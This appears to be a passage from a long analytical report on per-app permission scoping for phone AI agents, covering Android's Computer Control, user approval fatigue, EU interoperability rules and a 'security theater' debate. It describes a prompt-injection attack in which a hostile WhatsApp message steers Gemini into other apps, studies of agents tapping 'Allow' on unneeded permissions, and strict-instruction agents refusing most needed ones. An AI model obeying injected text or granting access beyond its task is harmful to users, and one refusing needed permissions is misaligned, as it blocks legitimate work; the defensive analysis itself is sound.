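Apple instead lets users choose which apps Siri can't read, through the Excluded Apps list added in iOS 27.2. EFF welcomed the list in October but said Google's equivalent controls were still hard to understand, according to Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini*.

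Google has concentrated on showing users what agents do. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision with new dashboard* that an August test version of Android 17 added a settings section for agents, which should also cover those from other companies. A dashboard can show users that an agent has access they didn't expect, but it doesn't remove that access. Google's December update, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, leads with expert security settings and protection against phone scams, neither of which narrows notification access. Whittaker said she was "cautiously optimistic" about Signal's talks with Apple and Google.

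### What a strict per-app limit would block

Whether a narrow grant can reach apps the user did not choose depends on whether it limits only the screen where the agent works or every way the agent can get data or act. The next table compares Computer Control's strict rule with a hypothetical stricter design, in which the system applies one list of permitted apps to everything the agent does, including notifications, screen reading and connections to online services. The entries are inferences from the two designs, not test results.

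| Crossing | Strict rule on the virtual display | One list for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Notification from an app that isn't permitted | Not blocked if the assistant also has notification access | Blocked |
| Assistant reads another app on the user's physical screen | Not blocked if a separate feature allows it | Blocked |
| Link that opens an app that isn't permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Link that opens inside a permitted app | Not blocked | Not blocked |
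| Fact or instruction saved in the agent's memory | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Text copied from one permitted app to another | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The stricter design would have kept Muse from reading Signal messages on Android unless the user had permitted Signal. It would also have stopped much of the SafeBreach attack. A hostile WhatsApp message couldn't have reached Gemini unless the user had permitted WhatsApp, and Gemini couldn't have opened Zoom or used Google Home without permission for those apps.

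If the user had permitted WhatsApp, the message would still have arrived, and Gemini could have read out a fake message from a friend. If they had also permitted Zoom, the attacker could have tried to start the video call. Blocking that attack would require a rule about what a WhatsApp message may cause the agent to do in Zoom, which a list of permitted apps can't express.

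## Who approves the permissions, and do they keep them narrow?

On Android, the user decides what a phone agent may do, so the agent's permissions stay narrow only as long as the user refuses those the task doesn't need. Some agents with full accessibility control also answer permission dialogs themselves, because they can press "Allow" like any other button.

People and agents both approve more permissions than a task needs. But people refuse some requests, and the wording, timing and number of requests affect how often they refuse.

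### How many people read permission screens

In 2011, just before a user installed an app, Android listed everything the app could do, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users that year and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, four of 24 participants looked (the researchers excluded one who had never installed an app without help). Ten of the 24 didn't know the list existed.

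Few people understood the permissions either. Only eight of 302 respondents answered three multiple-choice questions correctly. Some of the wording was misleading. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked thought it let an app charge their credit card, while only 35% knew it let the app make calls.

Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Three participants said they used to look at the permissions list but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed a permissions warning.

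Browser warnings did better. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

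Most people turned back when warned about malware and phishing sites, and those warnings were almost always right. People were more likely to ignore certificate warnings, which often appear because a harmless site has a configuration error.

Another possible cause of Chrome's high rate for certificate warnings is that Chrome repeated the warning every time a user visited a site with a faulty certificate. Firefox remembered an exception by default, so a user who accepted the certificate didn't see the warning for that site again. Repeated visits to a favorite site would raise Chrome's rate, and the extra warnings may also have made people pay less attention.

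A phone agent's permission dialog is more like the old installation list than a malware warning, because it appears when the user wants to get something done and accepting it is usually harmless. But today's dialogs are shorter and cover fewer permissions at once, so the 17% figure may be too pessimistic for them.

### What people let an agent share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with other software, in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. In five questions, the researchers included data the task didn't need.

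The study encouraged caution by opening with questions about privacy and warning participants beside every decision that the assistant or the other software might ask for too much. Even so, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, and only 3.0% never shared anything unnecessary. Participants also often withheld data that a task needed, though less often than they overshared.

People were more careful with sensitive data. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22.2% in finance, and they withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time. Uncertainty seemed to make them less careful. They shared the name of a workspace in the office chat app Slack in 88.9% of cases where the task didn't need it.

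Much of the oversharing came from misjudging what a task required. Participants had also selected the data they thought the assistant would need. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they had selected it as needed, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly left it out.

This is some reason to prefer permissions for named apps. Most people can tell that a grocery order needs the grocery app and not the messenger, but the list of things an accessibility service can do is much harder to relate to groceries. However, the participants were making decisions about data, not control of an app, and the assistant was imaginary. On their own phones, they might be more careful because the data is real, or less careful because they are in a hurry.

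### Supervising an agent while it works

A user who has granted too much can still stop the agent during the task. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well people do this on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could skip ahead to object or let run to approve.

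Operator had already done the same 16 tasks without supervision. It avoided the dark pattern in eleven of them and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With a person supervising, at least 90% of runs avoided the dark pattern in each of the eleven. The results for the other five were much worse:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when people worked alone | Avoided when people supervised Operator |
|---|---|---|
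| Pre-ticked box for sharing data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration presented as required | 40.0% | 25.0% |

So supervision was least reliable on the tasks where Operator had left the decision to the user. In four of the five, though, people did better supervising than working alone. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can account for a gap of nine points.

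The participants tended to look only where the agent was working. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." But they almost always examined explicit confirmation requests, such as those before an order.

Supervision, which Google calls the most important protection, may be weaker on a phone than in the study. The participants had nothing else to do, while a Gemini user can watch a video as the agent works. A request that interrupts the user will probably get more attention than a live view they can ignore, at least while such requests are rare.

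### What a 97% approval rate means

The clearest figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A better measure of care is how many dangerous commands people stop.

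Hyrax, a software blog, reports a test in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

If these rates applied to the agent with two permitted apps in the earlier example, its expected harm of $400 a year would change as follows:

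- with a person checking each action, $400 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ $346
- with the classifier, $400 × (1 − 0.89) = $44
- with both, if their errors were independent, about $38

There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would apply to phones. A programmer has to interpret a technical command, while a phone user may only have to notice a wrong delivery address. The figures also supported a change Anthropic wanted to make, which was to replace most of the requests with its own classifier. But the decline over a session is plausible for phones too, since an agent that asks about every message would soon reach 50 requests.

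Fatigue can also lead people to remove a protection entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an option, with "dangerously" in its name, that spares users interruptions by turning off every permission request.

People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety. Google says Gemini can also show the user an action plan to confirm before it begins a task in an app. Reviewing one plan carefully may be more useful than hurriedly approving twenty separate actions. But it doesn't protect against an injected instruction that the agent reads after the user has approved the plan.

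No published figures show how many Gemini users choose "Always allow", how many refuse a session, or how often users catch a harmful action on the virtual display.

### "Always allow", setup screens and locked phones

Gemini's screen automation settings offer "Always allow", "Do not allow" and "Ask every time", which was the default in a test version of Android.

How much "Always allow" widens the permission depends on whether it covers the assistant in every app or only in one, which is still unclear. Google's description of the setting suggests it covers every app. If so, a user who chooses it while ordering coffee may also have let Gemini open Slack next month without asking.

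People often leave defaults unchanged. Akhawe and Felt found that only about a fifth of Firefox users who overrode a certificate warning changed a default option while doing so.

Setup is a particularly bad time to ask for permissions, because the user wants to start using the agent and has no task to judge the request against. Meta's Muse obtained its notification access on Android during setup. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's maker also can't know in advance what users will ask it to do. A list of permissions requested at setup therefore has to be broad if the agent is to handle most requests. Phone makers have largely moved ordinary apps to asking for permissions at the moment of use, and an agent that asks for everything at setup undoes that change.

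Google has also prepared a permission that would let an approved app view and operate selected apps while the phone is locked. Digital Trends reports that the site Nerd's Chalk found a warning about it in the code of a test version of Android 17. The warning is clearer about what the user would be giving away than the earlier text, which referred only vaguely to screen automation based on the user's activity. The feature was inactive, and Google may change it before release.

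Users might have to enter a PIN before connecting such an app. They could also withdraw the app's control of the locked phone later without losing other functions, such as suggestions based on what is on the screen. A PIN would stop someone else from approving the permission on an unattended phone, but it wouldn't help the owner judge whether the agent needs that permission. Extra steps also don't reliably discourage people. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and only one in Firefox.

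The permission would still cover only selected apps. But it would let an agent work when nobody can see the live view, so any limits on what the agent may do in those apps would matter more.

### When the agent answers the dialog

Suppose a user asks an agent to set an alarm. The clock app requests microphone access so that people can stop alarms by voice. Setting an alarm doesn't require the microphone, but the dialog blocks the screen, and the quickest way to continue is to tap "Allow".

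*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents handle permission requests during 67 tasks in five apps: Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom, and a music player called PiMusic. At the third step of each task, an artificial Android permission dialog replaced the screen. The researchers ran each task with four kinds of request on each of four models, for a total of 1,072 trials.

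One category of requests covered permissions the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. The others covered permissions that offered a minor convenience, had little to do with the task, or were highly sensitive. The agent was supposed to refuse these or leave the decision to the user. Three experts checked the categories without seeing the models' answers and disputed only one case, whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone function.

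The researchers then repeated the trials with two additions to the agent's instructions. A short reminder told it to ask itself whether the task required the permission. A stricter version set out four steps and told the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary. The table shows how often the agents tapped "Allow":

| Model | Unneeded, no guidance | Unneeded, reminder | Unneeded, strict | Needed, no guidance | Needed, reminder | Needed, strict |
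|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The strict instructions nearly ended unnecessary grants, but they also made the agents refuse most of the permissions that the tasks needed. How much this matters depends on what apps usually ask for. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests are necessary. With Gemini's rates, the results would be:

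- without guidance, 7 unnecessary grants and no wrong refusals
- with the reminder, 2 unnecessary grants and 5 wrong refusals
- with the strict instructions, no unnecessary grants and 61 wrong refusals

Few people would keep an agent that wrongly refused 61 out of 100 requests. The reminder looks like the better tradeoff for Gemini, but it made GPT-5 refuse about two-thirds of the necessary permissions.

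Part of the trouble is that "necessary" can mean necessary for the action or for the outcome the user expects. An agent can set an alarm without permission for notifications, for example, but the alarm may never alert the user. The researchers tried instructions that told the agent to consider the expected outcome and gave the alarm as an example. With these instructions, Gemini granted 70.1% of the needed permissions and 3.5% of the unneeded ones, while GPT-5 granted only 30.9% of the needed ones.

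The agents' decisions also depended heavily on the current task and on which app made the request, both of which should have mattered less. In one comparison, Calendar requested the user's contacts, and the dialog gave sharing playlists as the reason, which makes little sense in any situation. Qwen approved this request in none of ten trials during music tasks but in 13 of 14 during calendar tasks. In another comparison, which used only calendar tasks, the four models together approved a request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from Calendar and in none when it came from PiMusic.

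The agents may have been checking whether the app fitted the task rather than whether the permission did. If so, they are most lenient with the app the user has asked them to operate, which also has the most opportunities to request permissions.

An unnecessary grant of this kind goes to the app, not the agent. The clock keeps its microphone access after the task ends, and the user may never find out. An agent with full accessibility control could also approve permissions for itself, but the study didn't test that.

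The study used a single agent framework. Its dialogs included a reason for the request, while Android's own dialog normally gives only the app and the permission. The agent's basic instructions didn't mention permissions, and it had no action for asking the user a question. A commercial agent with its own rules might do better. Some results also rest on very few tasks. For example, GPT-5 gave Zoom the microphone in only one of five attempts to join a video meeting.

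### Can an agent on a virtual display press "Allow"?

Under Computer Control, the agent probably can't approve permission requests itself, because Android's code keeps them off the virtual display. In the alarm example, the agent would never see the microphone dialog, so it couldn't approve it. No published test confirms this on a phone. The block comes from a rule Google wrote for Computer Control rather than from the use of a second screen, so another company's virtual display might show the dialogs.

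The unnecessary grants in *"Allow" to Achieve* are therefore mainly a risk of phone-wide control. A scoped grant with this block prevents them no matter how badly the model judges. If an app needs a new permission during a task, the user has to decide whether to grant it. Inattention is then a problem again, but the user is at least interrupted with an explicit question.

The block doesn't cover an app's own consent screens, which Android treats like any other part of the app. An app can use these screens to ask for permission to send advertising, publish an activity or share data with partners.

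Tang and colleagues found that agents handle such screens poorly unless their developers design them to stop. They tested four general-purpose models in a browser framework, and all four left a pre-ticked data-sharing box ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 mentioned the box in their reasoning but didn't untick it because the task didn't require that. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user, as their developers had instructed them to do for sensitive actions.

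### Permissions that expire

When a permission ends by itself, the user doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. Android already offers "Only this time" for the camera, microphone and location, and the "Allow" button for a single Computer Control session works the same way.

The benefit of expiring permissions grows as people try new apps. Suppose a user permanently permits one new app each month and stops using it a month later. The agent has one permitted app in January and twelve in December, or 6.5 on average. If an attacker can do $100 of damage in each app and takes control of the agent twice a year, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is 2 × $650 = $1,300 a year. If each permission expired after a month, the expected harm would be 2 × $100 = $200 a year.

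But if the permission ended with each session, someone who orders lunch through the agent every day would see a dialog every day. After a few weeks they would probably approve it without reading, or switch to "Always allow". The designers of Chrome and Firefox faced the same choice with certificate warnings. Chrome showed its warning repeatedly, while Firefox's exception never expired.

A permission could instead expire when the user hasn't needed it for a month. The lunch app would stay permitted without asking the user again, while the permission for a travel app last used in the summer would expire. Only tasks that the user starts should renew a permission, because otherwise a hijacked agent could renew its own access by opening the app.

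### Defaults that follow the task

Android could also default to the smallest permission that fits the request. If the user asks for groceries, the dialog would offer access to the grocery app for one session, and the user would have to take an extra step to add another app or make the permission permanent. People who accept the default without reading it would then grant only narrow access.

Computer Control already comes close, since the assistant has to name its target apps when it requests a session. It should choose them from the user's request alone, before it reads anything a stranger has written. If it can add an app during a task, a seller could use a product description to persuade it to request access to the user's notes app.

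Defaults could also differ by topic, with standing permission for music and a question each time for banking. That would match the preferences of participants in the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues. But topic is only a rough guide. In travel tasks, the same participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar data but only 17.8% of data from online storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

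### Approval by a separate component

The agent in the alarm example has a reason to press "Allow", because the dialog blocks it from finishing the task. *"Allow" to Achieve* proposes giving the decision to another component, which would approve well-tested, low-risk requests and pass the rest to the user. The researchers didn't build this component, but one of their small experiments comes close.

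In that experiment, a model's only job was to judge the dialog against the user's task, and it was instructed to refuse when uncertain. On eight calendar tasks with each of the four models, the judge approved none of the 32 irrelevant requests and only four of the 32 legitimate ones. A separate judge can evidently be as overcautious as an agent with strict instructions.

Wu, Yang and colleagues built a permission assistant that predicts each user's decisions from their earlier choices and those of similar people. It matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time for its most confident predictions. Without any record of a user's choices, it was right 66.9% of the time. Adding the choices from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8 percentage points.

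Such an assistant could spare people many dialogs, but its decisions could be unsafe even when it predicts the user's choice correctly. The participants shared a lot of data that the tasks didn't need, and an assistant that imitates them will do the same. At 85.1% accuracy, it would also go against the user's wishes in about one decision in seven.

Anthropic's classifier judges whether an action is dangerous, so its decisions don't depend on a user's habits. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which Anthropic published when the feature was still a preview, says the classifier may let a risky action through if the user's intention is unclear, and sometimes blocks a harmless one. If the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks, the user is eventually asked to decide. Anthropic still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

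Fixed rules are more predictable than any of these models. For example, Android's block on permission dialogs in Computer Control covers the whole category, without judging individual requests. Such rules suit decisions the agent should almost never make, such as whether to allow microphone access. They can't tell a useful message from a harmful one, so a model or a person still has to make those decisions.

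A sensible arrangement would leave the clearest requests to fixed rules, routine ones to a separate model, and the rest to the user. A user who sees ten requests instead of 100 is more likely to read them. But those ten would be the hardest, and Tang and colleagues found that people often get such decisions wrong.

The agent also must not be able to change the component. If the component runs inside the assistant's app, the company that wants the agent to finish more tasks also decides how strict the check is. Moving it into Android would keep a hijacked agent from changing it, but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest for Gemini, since Google makes both Gemini and Android.

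## Is scoping security theater?

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The security expert Bruce Schneier used the term in his book *Beyond Fear*. The head of the US Transportation Security Administration later applied it, in 2007, to confiscating cigarette lighters from airline passengers, according to Popik's collection of early uses, *Security Theater*.

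Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defined the term as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example was an ankle bracelet that sets off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of a maternity ward. The risk of abduction was only about one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent little harm, but they calmed parents who feared abduction more than the risk warranted. Schneier approved of that use, but wrote that security theater more often makes people feel safer than they are.

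His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines theater more strictly, by its effect, as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One example was the soldiers with unloaded guns at US airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A scoped grant that Android enforces isn't security theater under the stricter definition. Computer Control's strict rule blocks other apps whatever the model outputs. Under the older, looser rule, the user would probably see the same dialog and live view without that protection. Later text on Schneier's site says theater often depends on people not knowing the difference, because cosmetic measures can reassure those who don't understand security.

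### Who has made the charge

Nobody appears to have published the argument that per-app permissions for phone agents are security theater. The clearest similar argument is about programming agents. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Mario Zechner, who wrote the programming agent Pi, called the security measures in other programming agents "mostly security theater". He argued that once an agent can write and run code, those measures have failed.

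Zechner was criticizing the permission dialog. According to *Pi Coding Agent*, a profile of the tool, he recommends running the agent in a container, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A container is closer to a scoped grant than to full accessibility control. His argument also applies less to a Computer Control agent, which can tap, swipe and type in permitted apps but has no general ability to run code on the phone.

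Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who lead Android's security work at Google, wrote in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that "a qualification process without strong platform enforcement is mere security theater". They were objecting to European rules on how rival assistants qualify for access to Android, not to narrow permissions.

An analysis reported by IT Brief UK comes closest to calling the permissions themselves security theater, but doesn't do so. It argues that a deceived agent can still misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

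A critic could call scoped grants security theater by arguing that the permitted apps already hold what matters, that users approve everything, that visible limits encourage people to delegate more, or that scoping protects Google's position. Each argument depends on different facts.

### Do the permitted apps already hold what matters?

Scoping prevents very little if an attacker could do nearly all the damage through the permitted apps. In the earlier invented example, the user's twenty apps exposed $2,000 in total. Permitting a food app and a grocery app exposed 5% of that, while a food app and a bank app exposed 55%. For someone who permits their browser, email and main messenger, the share could approach 100%, and it would be mostly right to call scoping security theater.

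*AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control framework for agents, calls access control "necessary but insufficient" for security, because a framework can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent does the right thing.

The best argument against calling scoping security theater is that it limits the damage after an attacker hijacks the agent. AC4A treats the agent as untrusted from the start, so its limits are meant to hold even when the model obeys an attacker. The same reasoning supports a scoped grant. In the example, scoping cuts the most an attacker could take from $2,000 to $1,100, even with the bank app permitted. The attacker also loses powers that have little to do with the user's most valuable app, such as resetting the phone or installing software.

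The objection that scoping is security theater is a reason to choose the permitted apps carefully and limit what the agent can do in them. It doesn't justify full accessibility control, which exposes the bank app and everything else.

### Whittaker's objection to agents in the operating system

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, objects to the amount of access that useful agents seem to require. At Davos in January 2026, she told Bloomberg (2026) that building agents deeply into devices was "pretty perilous" for encrypted services. Her argument has four steps:

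1. To act effectively for a person, an agent needs access to many apps, including those that hold card details and contacts.
2. What the agent reads collects in its context window, the material that the model can draw on while it works.
3. Someone who hijacks the agent can get at all of that material.
4. Encryption no longer protects a message once the agent can read it on the phone.

Whittaker called this breaking "the blood-brain barrier between the application and the operating system". Android normally prevents apps from reading each other's data, and an agent that can read every app removes that separation.

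She also described such agents as having "effectively root permissions". Root access is unrestricted control of an operating system. An accessibility service is less powerful, since it can't open Signal's stored files directly, but it can still read the conversations on the screen.

App scoping addresses the first step for simple errands. An agent can buy groceries in a Computer Control session limited to the grocery app, where it has no Signal conversations to leak. Scoping helps less with personal tasks. To send birthday invitations, one of Bloomberg's examples, an agent might need the user's contacts, calendar and messenger. Once the user permits the messenger, the remaining three steps apply to everything in it.

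Scoping also doesn't resolve Whittaker's objection if the same assistant can read Signal's notifications or the physical screen through another feature. It leaves Google in control of the restrictions. Her proposed flag against AI access would cover more of these routes and give Signal some control.

### Do users approve everything?

A limit that the user sets offers little protection if the user agrees to every request. AC4A assumes that the user has granted the correct permissions, so its guarantees don't cover the decision to grant them, which is what the charge of security theater is about.

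Some evidence from programming agents supports the charge that scoping is security theater. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls human review "a formality", citing Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, which is close to the more recent figure of 97%. In Google's post on the European rules, Ashwini Rao, co-founder of the security company Eydle, says agents make consent fatigue far worse because their tasks have so many steps.

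But scoping would be theater only if assistants also asked for far more access than their tasks need. If an assistant asks for access to a grocery app, even a user who approves without reading gives it only that app. Google's list of supported apps and the ban on permission dialogs also apply without any decision by the user.

Careless approval becomes more dangerous if a hijacked agent can ask for access to more apps. Suppose the agent with two permitted apps could request the other eighteen during an attack, and users agreed 97% of the time. The expected harm would be 2 × ($200 + 0.97 × $1,800) = $3,892 a year, almost as much as the $4,000 with all twenty apps. Computer Control's limit on apps per session would keep the real figure lower, but Android still has good reason to treat a request for a new app mid-task differently from one at the start.

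Scoping can also help after a bad approval. Google has promised that the Privacy Dashboard will include a 24-hour record of the apps an agent has used, which a list of enabled accessibility services doesn't show. A user who finds an unfamiliar app in that record could use the promised per-app settings to withdraw that one permission and keep using the agent for groceries. An accessibility service has only one switch, so people may leave it on to avoid losing the agent altogether.

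A 24-hour record of the apps an agent used and an easy way to revoke its permissions are modest protections. The record won't help someone who finds a strange charge on their card statement three weeks later, and it doesn't show what the agent did inside each app. Revoking a permission doesn't unsend a message the agent has already sent. But both protections work for people who never read the original permission dialog.

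### Do visible limits encourage people to delegate more?

People may give an agent more tasks because narrow permissions make it seem safer. Schneier's main worry about security theater is that people feel more secure than they are, and this can happen even when the measure works.

Suppose a user delegates *n* tasks a year to an agent with full accessibility control, and the expected harm is *h* per task. The total is *hn*. Scoping leaves a fraction *r* of the harm per task, and the user responds by delegating *k* times as many tasks. The new total is

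*rh* × *kn* = (*r* × *k*) × *hn*

Total harm therefore falls only when *r* × *k* is below 1.

With invented numbers, suppose the user delegates 100 tasks a year at an expected harm of $2 each, or $200 in total. Scoping removes three-quarters of the harm, so *r* is 0.25 and each task now carries $0.50. The result depends on how much more the user delegates:

| Tasks a year | *k* | *r* × *k* | Total expected harm |
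|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | $50 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.75 | $150 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.00 | $200 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.25 | $250 |

The break-even value of *k* is 1/*r*, so a grant that removes most of the harm lets the user delegate much more before total harm rises. In the twenty-app example, permitting the food and grocery apps made *r* 0.05, so the user could delegate up to twenty times as much. Replacing the grocery app with the bank app made *r* 0.55, which lowered the limit to about 1.8 times as much.

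The two numbers can also rise together. A user who feels safe may give the agent access to a messaging app or stop watching it work, and either would increase the harm per task. If that raised *r* from 0.25 to 0.40 while the user delegated three times as many tasks, *r* × *k* would be 1.2, and the total would rise to $240.

Nobody appears to have measured *k* for phone agents. The closest evidence is anecdotal and again comes from programming. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, says that Claude Code feels like "a completely different product" without its approval requests. He has to pay constant attention when the requests are on, but can otherwise leave the agent to work on difficult problems while he does something else. His account shows how delegation can grow when supervision takes less effort, but he doesn't say by how much, and he had removed a protection rather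 than added one.

His later work is closer to scoping. In November 2026, Willison (2026) described a sandbox for programming agents, meant to let people try models on their own computers without worrying that a mistake or a prompt injection would damage the machine. Part of its purpose is to increase use by making people willing to run models they would otherwise avoid.

A company could measure *k* by randomly assigning users either a scoped agent or one with broader access, with the same model and features, and counting the tasks they delegate. It would also need to record which apps users let the agent access and how often they stop it. Google is in the best position to run such a trial by varying Gemini's limits, though giving some users a riskier agent would raise ethical problems.

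More total harm doesn't necessarily make the user worse off. At 500 tasks a year, the user in the table faces $50 more in expected harm than before but gets 400 more tasks done. This is a reasonable choice if the user knows the risk and values the time saved. Scoping is security theater if the user delegates those tasks because they wrongly believe the agent can't do any harm.

### Does scoping protect Google's position?

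Google decides which assistants may use Computer Control, so a critic could say that the security limits are an excuse for keeping competitors out. This would be right only if Google could let competitors in without losing the security benefit.

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open Android features to competing AI services under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest digital platforms. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must give those services free access to 11 features on the same terms as its own services. The features include AppFunctions and screen automation through Computer Control, which the Commission describes as "currently reserved for Google's services".

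The order applies to Android phones from every manufacturer. Google can't charge for access, add unnecessary friction or require users to make the rival their default assistant. It must also open any new functions it adds to these features as soon as its own services get them.

For screen automation and four other sensitive features, Google may limit access to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. The conditions have to be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial requirements. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. The main deadlines are:

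- February 1, 2027: Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- May 1, 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.
- August 1, 2027: Google must have opened the features, in Android 18.
- August 1, 2028: in Android 19, several assistants must be able to listen for their own wake words at the same time.

According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is legally binding, but the Commission can't impose fines in this type of proceeding because it isn't ruling on whether Google has broken the law. Courts can still review the decision.

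### Google's security objection

Google said in its first reply, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, that assistants already use Android safely because phone makers help vet them. It warned that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting.

Kleidermacher and Liderman gave a fuller account in August. They warn about prompt injection and say that standards for securing agents are still at an early stage. They also object to four parts of the decision:

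- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give screen automation to any app. Scammers could talk people into using it.
- Outside certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone maker.
- Google and phone makers wouldn't have the final authority to approve, suspend and remove agents.
- Certification doesn't cover continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which Google would have to offer to any app.

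The bypass is the most serious of these for screen automation. The Commission doesn't mention a bypass by name in its explanation, but says users can always consent to access for the assistants they install. If Google's description is right, a scammer could persuade someone to let a malicious app operate their other apps, and certification would protect only people who don't override it.

The complaints about certifiers and final authority seem overstated. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, finds that Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certifications and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

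Wolters Kluwer is concerned that Google keeps too much control. The restricted features are nearly the same ones a rival needs most, and an assistant can't match Gemini until it is certified. Some conditions are also hard to test, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies to trust.

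Apple (2026) also objected to the draft measures, telling the Commission in May that they would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Apple has its own platform to protect from similar orders, and Crofts (2026), in *Google flags security, innovation risks in EU’s AI interoperability case*, noted that Google was now using arguments Apple had long relied on. Twelve security specialists signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but might gain business from a certification program.

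Google's warnings could be right despite its commercial interest. Per-app limits restrict Gemini too, and Android could apply the same limits to a competitor. Vetting protects users from dishonest assistant makers, who could misuse every permitted app without any prompt injection. A scoped grant would only limit the damage to those apps. This is a good argument for vetting assistants before they get screen automation, but it doesn't show that Google must do the vetting.

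### Do excluded assistants turn to broader permissions?

If Google keeps rivals out of Computer Control, some may use an accessibility service instead, which would expose their users to more harm. Some evidence suggests that agents use broader access when they can get it. Meta's Muse used notification access on Android, and all four commercial agents in the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues used an accessibility service. But those tests date from 2025, before Gemini began using Computer Control, so being excluded from it can't explain why those four agents used an accessibility service.

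Other assistants don't operate apps. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services on Android every day within the normal limits for apps. Google Play's ban on autonomous use of accessibility services blocks the easiest route to wider control, though it doesn't apply to agents that users install from elsewhere.

A company can also get broad access through a phone maker. ByteDance did this with Doubao, which Zou and colleagues describe as integrated into the phone's system. According to Singapore Management University, the manufacturer ZTE gave Doubao system-level accessibility permissions without app developers' consent. Lawfare compares this access to a master key and reports that many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone within days, citing data security.

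The companies behind the apps may have had commercial reasons too. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU, warned that agents threaten apps' advertising income because people spend less time in them. He suggested that agent companies could pay for access and share revenue. So both sides in such disputes can have a financial reason to talk about security.

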